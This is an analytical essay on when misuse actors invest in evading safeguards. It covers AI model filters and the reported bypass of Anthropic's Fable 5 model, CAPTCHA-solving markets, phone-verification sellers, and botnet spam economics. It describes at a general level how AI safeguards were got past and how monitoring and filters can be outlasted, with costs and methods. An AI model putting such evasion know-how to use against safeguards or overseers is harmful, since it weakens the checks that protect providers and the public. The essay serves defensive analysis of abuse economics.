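# Predicting when misuse actors will invest in evading AI safeguards

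## The attacker's choice: adapt, move, pay or quit

Companies that sell access to AI models try to prevent or stop customers from using them for fraud, hacking, weapons research and other harm. The measures they use are called safeguards. People sometimes find a way around them, but this takes effort, and not everyone thinks it is worthwhile. Predicting who will make the effort is a problem in economics as much as in computer science. Spammers, advertising fraudsters and people who register fake accounts in bulk have faced the same decision about whether to evade safeguards for two decades.

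Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic put it back on sale with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more innocent requests during routine coding. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so the safeguard team must still estimate who will look for another way around the filter, how soon they will find one, and how much they will spend.

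### What each safeguard costs an attacker

A refusal occurs when a model declines a harmful request, as it was trained to do. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic staff work with the company's training teams so that the model declines to help with illegal activity and recognises attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. Someone who is refused once can ask again, and loses only the time that repeated attempts take.

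A content filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. Getting past a good one takes skilled work. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the company's newer filters and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal method, one that works across many forbidden questions. Some evasion methods also make the model less capable, cutting its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent, so an attacker who uses one gets the answers of a much weaker model. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and a paid tester's hours are only a rough guide to what a motivated criminal would need. The provider's costs are easier to measure. Anthropic's first filters added 23.7 percent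 to computing costs, and the newer system adds about 1 percent, so a provider has little reason to switch it off.

Misuse monitoring is the review of account activity to find abuse, followed by bans, identity checks or reports to the authorities. It is slower than a filter, but it can detect patterns across many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That count covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so it is a poor guide to the number of determined attackers. For a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned over a year.

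A banned attacker loses the account and whatever it took to open it. A few also face legal risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to compare bans with other obstacles. Its hypothetical developer has a separate team of testers get around its identity checks, measures how long this takes, and adds that time to the hours an attacker would need to get past refusals and filters.

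### Four responses

A courier who has always parked illegally in a loading bay now finds a traffic warden there every morning. The courier could print a false permit. This is adaptation, which means spending money, time or skill to keep attacking the same target after a defence appears. Parking in an unpatrolled bay two streets away would be displacement, which means moving to another target, tool or provider instead of defeating the defence. The courier could also keep using the same bay and raise their rates to cover the tickets. This is absorbing the cost, which means continuing as before and accepting the extra cost that the defence adds to each attempt. Dropping the city-centre round altogether would be exit, which means giving up the activity.

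A provider can easily confuse these four responses. Bad requests stop arriving in both displacement and exit, so a provider that sees only its own traffic may count an attacker who moved to a competitor as a success. Displacement can also be partial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, so an actor can take one refused task elsewhere and keep the rest with the original provider.

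Adapting to a safeguard and absorbing its cost differ mainly in timing, since an attacker who adapts pays in advance for something that may stop working, while one who absorbs the cost pays a little each time. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied this choice in the market for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. An attacker could commission software to read the puzzles or pay people about a dollar per thousand to solve them. The paper concluded that the puzzles were an acceptable cost of doing business for well-motivated attackers. On sites with little worth stealing, the same small cost could make abuse pointless.

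### When evasion pays

Motoyama and colleagues also stated that solving software makes sense only if it brings in more than it costs before the website detects it and changes the puzzle, and if it is cheaper than hiring people. In their example, a solver costs $10,000 to write and gets 30 percent of puzzles right, while human labour costs 50 cents per thousand correct answers. The software then has to produce 20 million correct answers, from over 65 million attempts, before it becomes cheaper than hired workers. The value of the fake accounts does not affect this comparison, because the attacker gets them either way.

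The same reasoning carries over to AI safeguards once the threat of punishment is added. An attacker should invest in evasion when

(g1 − g0) × T > C + pL

where

- g1 is the attacker's monthly net gain with the evasion;
- g0 is the monthly net gain from the next-best option, meaning what the attacker would earn without evading this safeguard;
- T is the evasion's useful life in months, the time it works before the defender detects it and responds;
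- C is the cost of building the evasion;
- p is the added chance of punishment, and L is the size of that punishment in money.

Both gains are net of running costs, so retries and lost accounts reduce g1, while development work counts toward C. The rule compares adapting with the next-best option, which is whichever of moving, paying or quitting would benefit the attacker most.

Some invented figures show how g0 can determine whether an attacker invests in evasion. A fraudster could make $4,000 a month by evading the safeguards on a leading model, or $3,500 a month with a weaker open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run so that the developer can neither monitor nor ban the user. The evasion costs $3,000 to build, should last two months, and adds legal risk equivalent to another $200. Over those two months it would bring in only $1,000 more than the weaker model, which is less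 than the $3,200 total cost, so the fraudster uses the weaker model. An analyst who compared the full $8,000 payoff with the $3,200 cost would wrongly predict investment. If the weaker model were bad enough at the job to bring in only $1,500 a month, evading the same safeguards would gain $5,000 and be worth the cost.

The comparison with other opportunities goes back to the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have different costs and benefits from other people, but not necessarily different basic motivations.

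AI developers have begun to reason in a similar way. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. One example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have counted as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output scores zero.

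The Fable 5 episode can also be read this way. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, g1 − g0 for that bypass was close to zero, and hardly anyone had reason to invest in it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion while its model was off the market, but several of the comparison models are publicly available, so others can check. When the new filter blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic treats blocked biology questions in a similar way. The older model has its own safeguards, but when it does answer, Anthropic itself is supplying the attacker's next-best option.

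g0 differs between attackers. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who lack other routes to a comparable capability. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, while an opportunist usually can't do any of these. So the actors most able to build an evasion may often need one least. The next-best option also improves over time. If a good substitute appears while an evasion still works, the evasion immediately loses most of its value, whatever the defender does.

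Safeguards act on the remaining terms. A strong filter raises C. Quick repair shortens T. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' work updates its model and filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks, so a method would work for at most about a day after the developer detected it. Monitoring also shortens T, and it raises p. The rule is probably too simple here, because multiplying p by L implies that doubling the chance of punishment deters exactly as much as doubling its severity, but Becker records a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more. If they are right, the rule understates the effect of monitoring on attackers who can be prosecuted. For attackers in countries that will not prosecute them, pL may be close to zero however good the monitoring is.

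### Building for sale

So far the attacker builds a tool for personal use. A toolmaker faces a different sum, and invests when

buyers × monthly price × T > C

The fraudster in the earlier example would not spend $3,000 to gain $500 a month for two months. But thirty such fraudsters might each pay a toolmaker $100 a month for the finished evasion. That brings the toolmaker $6,000 over the two months and leaves every buyer better off, so the toolmaker builds a workaround that no single user would. The next-best option still caps the price, because none of the thirty will pay more than the $500 a month that the evasion adds over that option.

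Sales of this kind are well documented in the CAPTCHA trade. Motoyama and colleagues bought Xrumer, a forum-spamming program with a built-in CAPTCHA solver, for $540. Another developer offered them a solver for a harder type of CAPTCHA for $6,500 on a non-exclusive basis, so he could also sell it to others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev (2024) expect a small set of criminal organisations to supply AI-based tools to many customers. Their position paper presents no data, but if they are right, the toolmaker's condition will become easier to meet.

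The formula treats its terms as independent, but a tool with more buyers is easier to notice and so may stop working sooner. When many people used the same CAPTCHA solver, the share of correct answers across the site shifted, and site owners who noticed this changed the puzzle. A careful seller may therefore prefer a few customers at a high price. Sellers also run legal risks, which a fuller version of the condition would add to C.

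### Why look at spam, ad fraud and CAPTCHAs?

Either condition is currently difficult to apply to AI misuse because most of the numbers are missing. Providers publish only selected cases, and attackers publish nothing. Older abuse economies are much better documented. Defenders and attackers there responded to each other many times, so researchers can see what happened after the tenth filter as well as the first. Prices were also public. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes forums, chat channels and web shops where specialists openly advertised fake accounts, stolen cards and puzzle-solving. A spammer selling imitation handbags on Twitter could buy accounts from one supplier, who bought the puzzle-solving and phone verification from others. In a few cases the criminals' own sales records leaked, and researchers could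 compare a defence's intended effect with its actual effect on revenue.

This evidence over-represents people who buy and sell in the open, and a rule about prices fits those people best. Thomas and colleagues warn that cautious criminals who avoid forums, and groups that do everything in-house, are largely invisible to researchers.

A more serious doubt is that the motives for AI misuse are more mixed than those in the older underground economy. Thomas and colleagues treat profit as the force that shaped that economy, with fame and politics as side uses of the same services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals alongside criminals after money. Bloomberg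 Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that the model refused. It is hard to say what g1 would be for that user. No customer pays for the campaign, and OpenAI described the wider effort behind it as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

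The rule does not strictly need money. Becker wrote of utility, and a propaganda office with a budget and a deadline still has to choose between trying to get around a model's refusal and switching to a different model. But an analyst can't read the office's gain off a price list. Clymer and colleagues meet the same difficulty with lone individuals who want to cause large-scale harm, so they estimate how many hours such a person would be willing to work at an attempt and how many of those hours the safeguards would use up. The estimates of willingness come from surveys of experts, because there is no market to observe. For actors of this kind, an analyst can use the rule to predict which way a change in g0, T or C should push them, but not to predict with any confidence the point at which they will give up.

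## CAPTCHAs and phone checks on new accounts

People who register fake accounts in bulk buy most of what they need by the thousand from sellers who post their prices. Each account requires a solved CAPTCHA and, on many sites, a phone number that can receive a code. Researchers have tracked the prices of both and can see how they moved when a website changed its defences.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

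Motoyama and colleagues took part in both sides of this trade. As customers, they opened accounts with eight solving services in the autumn of 2009 and sent each one a puzzle every five minutes for up to 133 days. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplied many other sites. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. Most services got 86 to 89 percent of answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds, well within the time a sign-up page allows.

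The researchers also posed as workers on two job sites, Kolotibablo and PixProfit, which supplied the labour for two of the services, Antigate and DeCaptcher. To avoid solving puzzles for spammers themselves, they used software that sent each puzzle back to the same service as a paid order and submitted the answer another worker typed. Posing as workers let them see what other customers were attacking. Over 82 days, Microsoft's puzzles made up 26 percent of the work on one site and 43 percent on the other, and five targets accounted for at least three-quarters of the work on both. The owner of another solving service, whom the paper calls Mr. E, gave some details of the business in an anonymous interview.

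Almost anyone can solve a CAPTCHA, so the services hired wherever pay was lowest. In 2007, advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles. The typical offer fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. To find out where the workers were, Motoyama and colleagues sent out puzzles that asked for the current time. Of the 1,583 usable answers, 78 percent matched the time zone that covers China. Customers usually paid about $2 per thousand in 2010, or $1 at the cheapest services. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that Antigate was charging 70 cents to $1, and calculated that even the best-paid worker would earn $2.88 for an eight-hour day.

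Sellers who tried to charge more had trouble keeping their customers. GYC Automator, a program for creating accounts in bulk, came with a link to a solving service that charged over $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. An independent developer wrote an add-on that sent the CAPTCHAs to DeCaptcher instead, for $2 per thousand.

Cheap labour also made it less worthwhile to trick people into solving CAPTCHAs for free. According to a popular story, criminals did this by making visitors to pornographic websites solve one before they could see a picture. Stefan Savage, one of Motoyama's co-authors, wrote in the comments under the Krebs on Security article that a thousand solved CAPTCHAs were worth about $1, while the site's owner could sell a thousand visits to other sites for $2 or $3. Savage thought the scheme had made more sense in 2007, when a thousand solutions could sell for $10.

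### Why software did not pay

Instead of hiring people, attackers could write a program to read the puzzles. In the earlier example from Motoyama and colleagues, a $10,000 program with 30 percent accuracy must make about 67 million attempts before it becomes cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved.

The program would pay for itself sooner at a service that handles more puzzles. The researchers measured DeCaptcher's capacity at about 15 puzzles a second, or 1.3 million a day if it were always busy, and 38 percent of the puzzles on its job site came from reCAPTCHA. That comes to about half a million reCAPTCHA puzzles a day, so the program would pay for itself in about 135 days against labour at 50 cents per thousand puzzles. At the $1 per thousand that DeCaptcher's workers actually earned, it would take about 67 days.

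Judging by one program, a developer could expect about 40 days of use from CAPTCHA-solving software. On December 15, 2009, a blog reported that reCaptchaOCR, written as a demonstration, could read reCAPTCHA's puzzles. By January 24, 2010, reCAPTCHA had switched to a new design, and as of that summer nobody had updated the program to match. Its accuracy was only 18 percent on the design in use when it came out. Even at 30 percent accuracy and full capacity, a service of DeCaptcher's size would not have recovered $10,000 before the puzzle changed. Mr. E had tried such software, found that each program stopped working too soon, and told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

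CAPTCHAs gave defenders an unusual advantage. In most computer security contests, such as the one between virus writers and antivirus companies, the attacker produces new material and the defender has the much harder task of recognising it. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles. A website could easily change its puzzle, and some well-run sites kept a replacement ready.

The success of the forum-spamming program Xrumer after 2006 brought a surge of spam. Most of the sites it targeted changed their CAPTCHAs, and its developer wrote new solvers. Version 5.0, released in October 2008, could read the standard CAPTCHAs on at least four major forum packages. Motoyama and colleagues installed later releases of two of those packages and found that the new CAPTCHAs defeated version 5.0. In August 2009 the developer connected Xrumer to two human solving services, and by June 2010 its own solvers could read the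 standard CAPTCHA on only one major forum package. Xrumer still used its own solvers where they worked and sent all other CAPTCHAs to the human services.

Xrumer's developer could invest in evasion more easily than most because he could spread the cost over many buyers at $540 each. That didn't help much when each solver soon stopped working. He added human solving, which let him stop adapting to every new puzzle and shifted the cost to his customers, who paid a fraction of a cent per attempt.

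Human solving services also had to adjust to new kinds of puzzle, but it cost them less. On December 8, 2009, Microsoft introduced Asirra on its site Club Bing, which asked people to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later, DeCaptcher began selling Asirra solutions at $4 per thousand, double its base price. Its workers got 46.5 percent right and took a median of 39 seconds, against 17 seconds for ordinary puzzles. As far as the researchers could tell, DeCaptcher did not pass the extra money on to its workers. ImageToText, the most expensive service in the study, did not advertise Asirra support, yet its workers solved 40 percent of a home-made version and improved over 12 days. Asirra therefore delayed DeCaptcher by about five weeks, and then raised the price to attackers by a fifth of a cent per solution.

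### The least an account must earn

A fifth of a cent can still matter to someone who sends spam. Motoyama and colleagues estimate when a fake webmail account pays for its CAPTCHA, using an earlier measurement that put the income from pharmaceutical spam at about $0.00001 per message. If c is the cost of a solved puzzle and r is the revenue per message, the account has to send

c ÷ r = $0.001 ÷ $0.00001 = 100 messages

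before it covers the cost of the puzzle. If the provider usually closes such accounts after 50 messages, the spammer loses money on each one. At $10 per thousand, the 2007 rate of pay, the account would have had to send 1,000.

The paper warns against relying on the exact number, because the revenue figure comes from one study of spam sent by a cheaper route. Spammers could pay over 100 times as much to send messages from webmail accounts, and if income per message were higher in the same proportion, a single message would cover the cost of solving the CAPTCHA. The structure of the calculation is more useful than the result because it shows that a CAPTCHA sets a minimum value for worthwhile abuse. People whose schemes earn less than that per account have to find a cheaper target or stop, while those who earn more continue with a slightly smaller profit.

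This should leave fewer, more efficient attackers in the market, and Mr. E's customers fit that description. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them accounted for 75 percent of his traffic. Many ordinary businesses also depend on a few large customers, so this is weak evidence that the cost of CAPTCHAs drove small attackers away.

The calculation also suggests when a site should use a more expensive defence. Text-message checks and account reviews cost the provider money and annoy honest users, and they only need to stop an account before it turns a profit. Motoyama and colleagues argue that a site should introduce them just before the attacker breaks even. Google was already doing something similar in 2010. After a user passed a CAPTCHA, it asked for a phone check if something else looked suspicious, such as several sign-ups from the same internet address.

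### Phone numbers

Google's phone checks seemed to work at first. Motoyama and colleagues noted in a footnote that Gmail accounts, which had typically cost $8 per thousand on the underground market, had become "hard to come by at any price". They called this evidence anecdotal and expected criminals to respond by renting out infected smartphones. In 2022, Trend Micro described phone-verification sellers doing this.

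The shortage of Gmail accounts had ended well before then. In *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) spent ten months studying sellers of Google accounts that had already passed a phone check. They bought 4,695 of these accounts and examined a sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand, when Yahoo accounts cost $8. Every account in the first batch worked on delivery, although Google disabled 68 percent within a month. CAPTCHAs hardly slowed the sellers. Google showed them a puzzle in 56 percent of registrations, and they solved it correctly 96 percent of the time, which suggested that people were solving the puzzles.

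The spam calculation roughly shows how much more the phone check required. The figures below are all based on earnings of $0.00001 per message. If webmail spam earns more, every number in the last column falls by the same factor.

| What the spammer buys | Cost each | Messages needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHA, cheapest service in 2010 | $0.001 | 100 |
| Gmail account before it became scarce | $0.008 | 800 |
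| Phone-verified Google account, cheapest in 2014 study | $0.085 | 8,500 |
| Phone-verified Google account, dearest in 2014 study | $0.50 | 50,000 |

During the study, the price of a phone-verified Google account fell by 30 to 40 percent across the market. Thomas and colleagues link the fall to free internet phone numbers, which spared sellers the expense of real ones, and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. In January 2014, Google blocked some internet numbers and limited how many accounts a user could verify with other such numbers. The price then returned to its earlier level.

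In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts to see how the sellers had adapted. Before the change, 80 percent of the accounts they bought had used numbers from one American carrier, Bandwidth.com, but now only 12 percent did. Sellers were still targeting Google, but they had moved to internet phone services that it had not seen them use before, and were using each number as many times as it allowed. In the slides for their talk, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the researchers recommend that defenders watch underground prices as an early warning. A provider can see that the price of its accounts has dropped by a third even if it doesn't know that sellers have found a cheap source of phone numbers.

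In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what sellers charge to pass a text-message check. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, passing a check cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to laws that require photo ID.

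High phone number prices in a country protect a platform only if the attacker needs a number from that country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing, so the attacker can buy wherever numbers are cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show users each other's phone numbers, which makes a foreign account easier to spot. Passing the phone check costs an average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and 89 cents on Telegram, compared with 8 cents on Meta and 10 cents on X. The University of Cambridge team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the countries about to vote rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, probably because of extra demand. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

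These prices cover a single step, which does not always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large seller worked 21 percent of the time, while another's worked over 90 percent of the time. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms can now detect. Finished accounts cost far more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a shop that advertises accounts for 11 platforms at $2.10 to $40 each.

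Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". That is true for the kind of influence campaign he describes, which might use hundreds of accounts. Passing 500 checks would cost about $50 with British numbers and less than $2,500 even with Japanese ones. A spammer who needs a million accounts would pay $80,000 at 8 cents each and have to earn it back from very small amounts per message, so a phone check that has no effect on a propagandist can still stop a bulk spammer.

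Roozenbeek calls the need for phone numbers and SIM hardware a choke point, meaning a resource that an illegal business needs, can get from only a few suppliers, and is slow to replace. The index includes one early test of this. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers as of September 2025, though sellers based in Russia went on offering numbers from other countries. Britain has made it illegal to run SIM farms, which are large banks of SIM cards for receiving verification codes, and the researchers suggest using the index to measure the law's effect once it is in force. If buyers can switch to another country's numbers as easily as they can for Facebook, the price of British numbers may rise without much effect on the number of fake accounts.

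### What machine vision changed

The price of getting past CAPTCHAs stayed about the same after 2010, even though the tests changed a great deal. In 2013 Google began moving from distorted text to tests that also judge how a visitor behaves on the page. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found in *C-FRAME* that human solving services had rebuilt their systems to handle the new tests and were charging $1 to $4 per thousand. Antigate's job site, Kolotibablo, was still operating.

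The same team posed as workers, as Motoyama had, but made every job fail so that no attacker got an answer from them. Over 92 days in 2023, they recorded 425,257 requests to solve CAPTCHAs on 1,417 websites. About 60 percent were for Twitter, mostly to create fake accounts. Others came from ticket touts, people trying to log in to PlayStation accounts, and someone booking appointments at a Spanish visa site in China. Nguyen and colleagues sampled only two services, which may have attracted an unusual number of Twitter's attackers.

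By then software had begun to compete with the human services. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared a program with five of them on Google's picture puzzles. The program was about as accurate, answered more than 3.5 times as fast as the quickest human service, and cost almost nothing to run. *How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested CapSolver, a commercial service that advertised fully automated solving. For every type of puzzle the researchers priced, CapSolver was cheaper than the four services that advertised human workers.

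| Puzzle | Cheapest human service, per thousand | CapSolver, per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha | $1.79 | $0.60 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | $0.95 | $0.80 |
| GeeTest | $1.79 | $0.60 |
| Distorted text | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| FunCaptcha | $2.50 | $2.00 |

CapSolver got more than 80 percent right on most types of CAPTCHA, and Jin and colleagues concluded from its speed and consistency that it really was using software. FunCaptcha was the exception: when they tested it on the sign-up page for Microsoft's Outlook, CapSolver and two of the human services reported every puzzle as unsolvable.

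Motoyama and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a technological breakthrough could make software worthwhile. That breakthrough was general image recognition. A program written for one style of distorted text became useless when the style changed, and its owner had to pay for another. A model that already recognises most everyday objects needs much less work to handle a new set of pictures. Suppose each update costs $100 (an invented figure) instead of $10,000. The program recovers that cost after replacing 200,000 human answers at 50 cents per thousand, which a service producing 15 correct answers a second could do in under four hours. A website would have to redesign its puzzle several times a day to make the update unprofitable.

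Salman and Bicakci (2026) simulated such a contest in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*. Every month for a simulated year, the website altered its pictures to confuse the attacker's program, and each time the program recovered without help from a person. The alterations could cut one component's accuracy to zero, so they still worked for a while, but they no longer destroyed the attacker's investment. Real websites have more options, such as new types of puzzle and checks on the visitor's behaviour.

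Small models, rather than the most capable ones, made software solvers cheap. Salman and Bicakci cite a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that cost $24 per thousand solutions, more than the most expensive service in the 2010 study charged. Small models that run on the attacker's own machine avoid this cost. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, used free models on an ordinary laptop and passed reCAPTCHA in 92.6 percent of 500 sessions. They also showed that a person with no technical background could defeat it with an AI assistant's help, and they suggest that picture puzzles may no longer be useful.

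Some specialised work still improves results. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that training an open model on these puzzles raised its success rate from 39 to 84 percent, while the general models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 57 and 60 percent. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 46.8 percent of puzzles across 20 newer families. Its best run used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long surpassed, so the remaining puzzles may soon be solvable too.

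Prices for attackers have changed less than these results might suggest. *6 Best CAPTCHA Solving Services for Web Scraping* (Karatas) listed prices of roughly $0.60 to $2 per thousand solutions in December 2025. Its publisher, the industry analyst firm AIMultiple, gives paying customers the top places in the list, but the prices agree with the earlier figures. AIMultiple also reports that the service 2Captcha, which began with human solvers, has added AI. At 80 cents per thousand, a million solutions cost $800, so a customer who needs that many could save at most $800 by building a solver. Few customers would build and maintain one for that, even with free models. The services solve enough puzzles to benefit from building their own, and they have been the ones to invest.

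The effect of cheap CAPTCHA-solving software on a website depends on the site's other defences. If a blog or small forum has only a CAPTCHA, abuse used to be worthwhile only if each attempt brought in at least about a tenth of a cent. That minimum is now close to zero for anyone who runs a free model, so abuse that was too unprofitable in 2010 may be worth doing now. If a site also requires a phone number, the software saves attackers the same tenth of a cent out of a total cost of 8 cents or more.

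### Going after a supplier

Microsoft tried to disrupt the trade itself by targeting Storm-1152, its name for a group in Vietnam that sold Microsoft accounts and CAPTCHA solutions on ordinary public websites, with video tutorials and customer support. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023) states that the group created about 750 million accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Even $10 million in earnings would be little more than a cent per account. The buyers included Octo Tempest, an extortion gang for which that price would be negligible.

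Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how the group changed its business as defences improved. It first sold tools that customers used to get through sign-up checks themselves. When it sensed that Microsoft was detecting them, it began creating the accounts itself and selling them ready-made. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order in New York and seized the group's websites and American infrastructure. Sign-ups for Microsoft accounts immediately fell by about 60 percent, close to the share Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. So most of the missing sign-ups were probably fake, and buyers evidently could not find another supplier of that size straight away.

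A Microsoft lawyer said the group's activity fell to almost zero "for quite some time". Then Storm-1152 returned with a new site, RockCAPTCHA, which specialised in the puzzles that protect Microsoft's sign-up page. Those puzzles come from the security company Arkose Labs, which also makes FunCaptcha, the test that CapSolver could not solve in 2023. When general services cannot solve a puzzle, there is an opening for a specialist. Microsoft went back to court the following July and took control of RockCAPTCHA too. Arkose also saw the group trying to hire AI engineers, including doctoral students and professors, to build better evasion tools.

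Most of this account comes from Microsoft and from Arkose, which sells the defence, and neither could see how many buyers moved on to other websites. Storm-1152's behaviour is easier to interpret. Its buyers could look for another seller or attack a different site, but Storm-1152 earned its money by defeating these checks, so its alternatives were probably poor. It could also spread an engineer's pay over many customers. The group rebuilt its business even after Microsoft had publicly named three of its members, who were in Vietnam, and referred them to American law enforcement.

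## Email spam: filters and botnet shutdowns

In the late 2000s, most bulk spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. The computers' owners paid for the electricity and the internet connection, usually without knowing it. Mail providers paid for the servers and filters that handled the spam, and recipients spent time deleting whatever got through. The operator paid for programmers, a few control servers and a supply of web addresses. Sending another million messages cost the operator almost nothing, so if a filter stopped half the messages, the operator could send twice as many.

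### One sale in twelve million messages

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues got inside a working botnet called Storm to measure what this spam earned. Storm's operator ran a few master servers that issued orders. Infected computers called workers collected the orders and sent the spam, and other infected computers relayed messages between the workers and the master servers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm began to use as relays. They altered some of the orders these machines relayed, so that the spam linked to their copy of an online pharmacy instead of the real one. The workers would have sent the same people the same spam anyway.

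Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempted checkout as a sale. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in the spring of 2008.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
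| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The campaign produced about one sale for every 12 million messages. The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that they were handling 1.5 percent of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet would have brought in about $7,000 a day. If it earned as much every day as it did on days when the campaign was active, it would bring in $3.5 million a year. The pharmacy would probably keep half and pay the spammer the rest as commission.

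The estimate rests on only 28 sales. Chance could easily have produced between 19 and 40, which would put daily revenue between roughly $4,700 and $10,000. Revenue would also be lower if some buyers' cards failed, and higher if customers bought again. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns.

Even with that much uncertainty, the margin was clearly thin. For each million messages:

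- sales = $2,731.88 ÷ 347.6 = $7.86
- commission at one half = $3.93
- market price of having someone else send them = just under $80

A spammer who hired a botnet at the market price would have lost about $76 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves. The pharmacy mail also went to much the same addresses as the mail that spread Storm to new computers, including addresses taken from infected machines. If the operators were sending the spam themselves, their main cost would be paying programmers, and the researchers guessed that the work took two or three good ones.

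Sales of $7.86 per million messages round to the revenue per message used earlier to calculate when a webmail account covers the cost of its CAPTCHA. A fee of $4 per million messages would have taken the spammer's whole commission. Kanich and colleagues concluded that spammers with such small profits should be vulnerable to new defences. But this depends on whether a defence raises costs that the spammer pays. A filter mostly increases the number of messages needed per sale, and the owners of the hijacked computers pay to send them.

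Blacklists of computers known to send spam came closer to costing the operator money. Of 40,864 Storm workers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one widely used list. Workers that were listed only after receiving their orders were typically added within an hour and a half, and most mail domains accepted less mail from a worker once it was listed. But the operator could replace workers cheaply. In a second campaign, which used fake electronic postcards to spread Storm, one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program. The same number of messages advertising the pharmacy would have brought in about $2 in sales.

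Good filters protected the people who had them. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one in 15,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo let in fewer, and Hotmail let in none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let in about one in 760. Many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filter, and the spammer could reach them with the same mailing, so he could make a living without getting past Hotmail's filter.

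### Which disguises lasted

Spammers also changed their messages to get past filters. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb tried to measure how long such changes lasted. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules that each look for one feature of spam. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, Pu and Webb found that 48 percent of the features died out or nearly did, 13 percent persisted, and the other 39 percent fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern.

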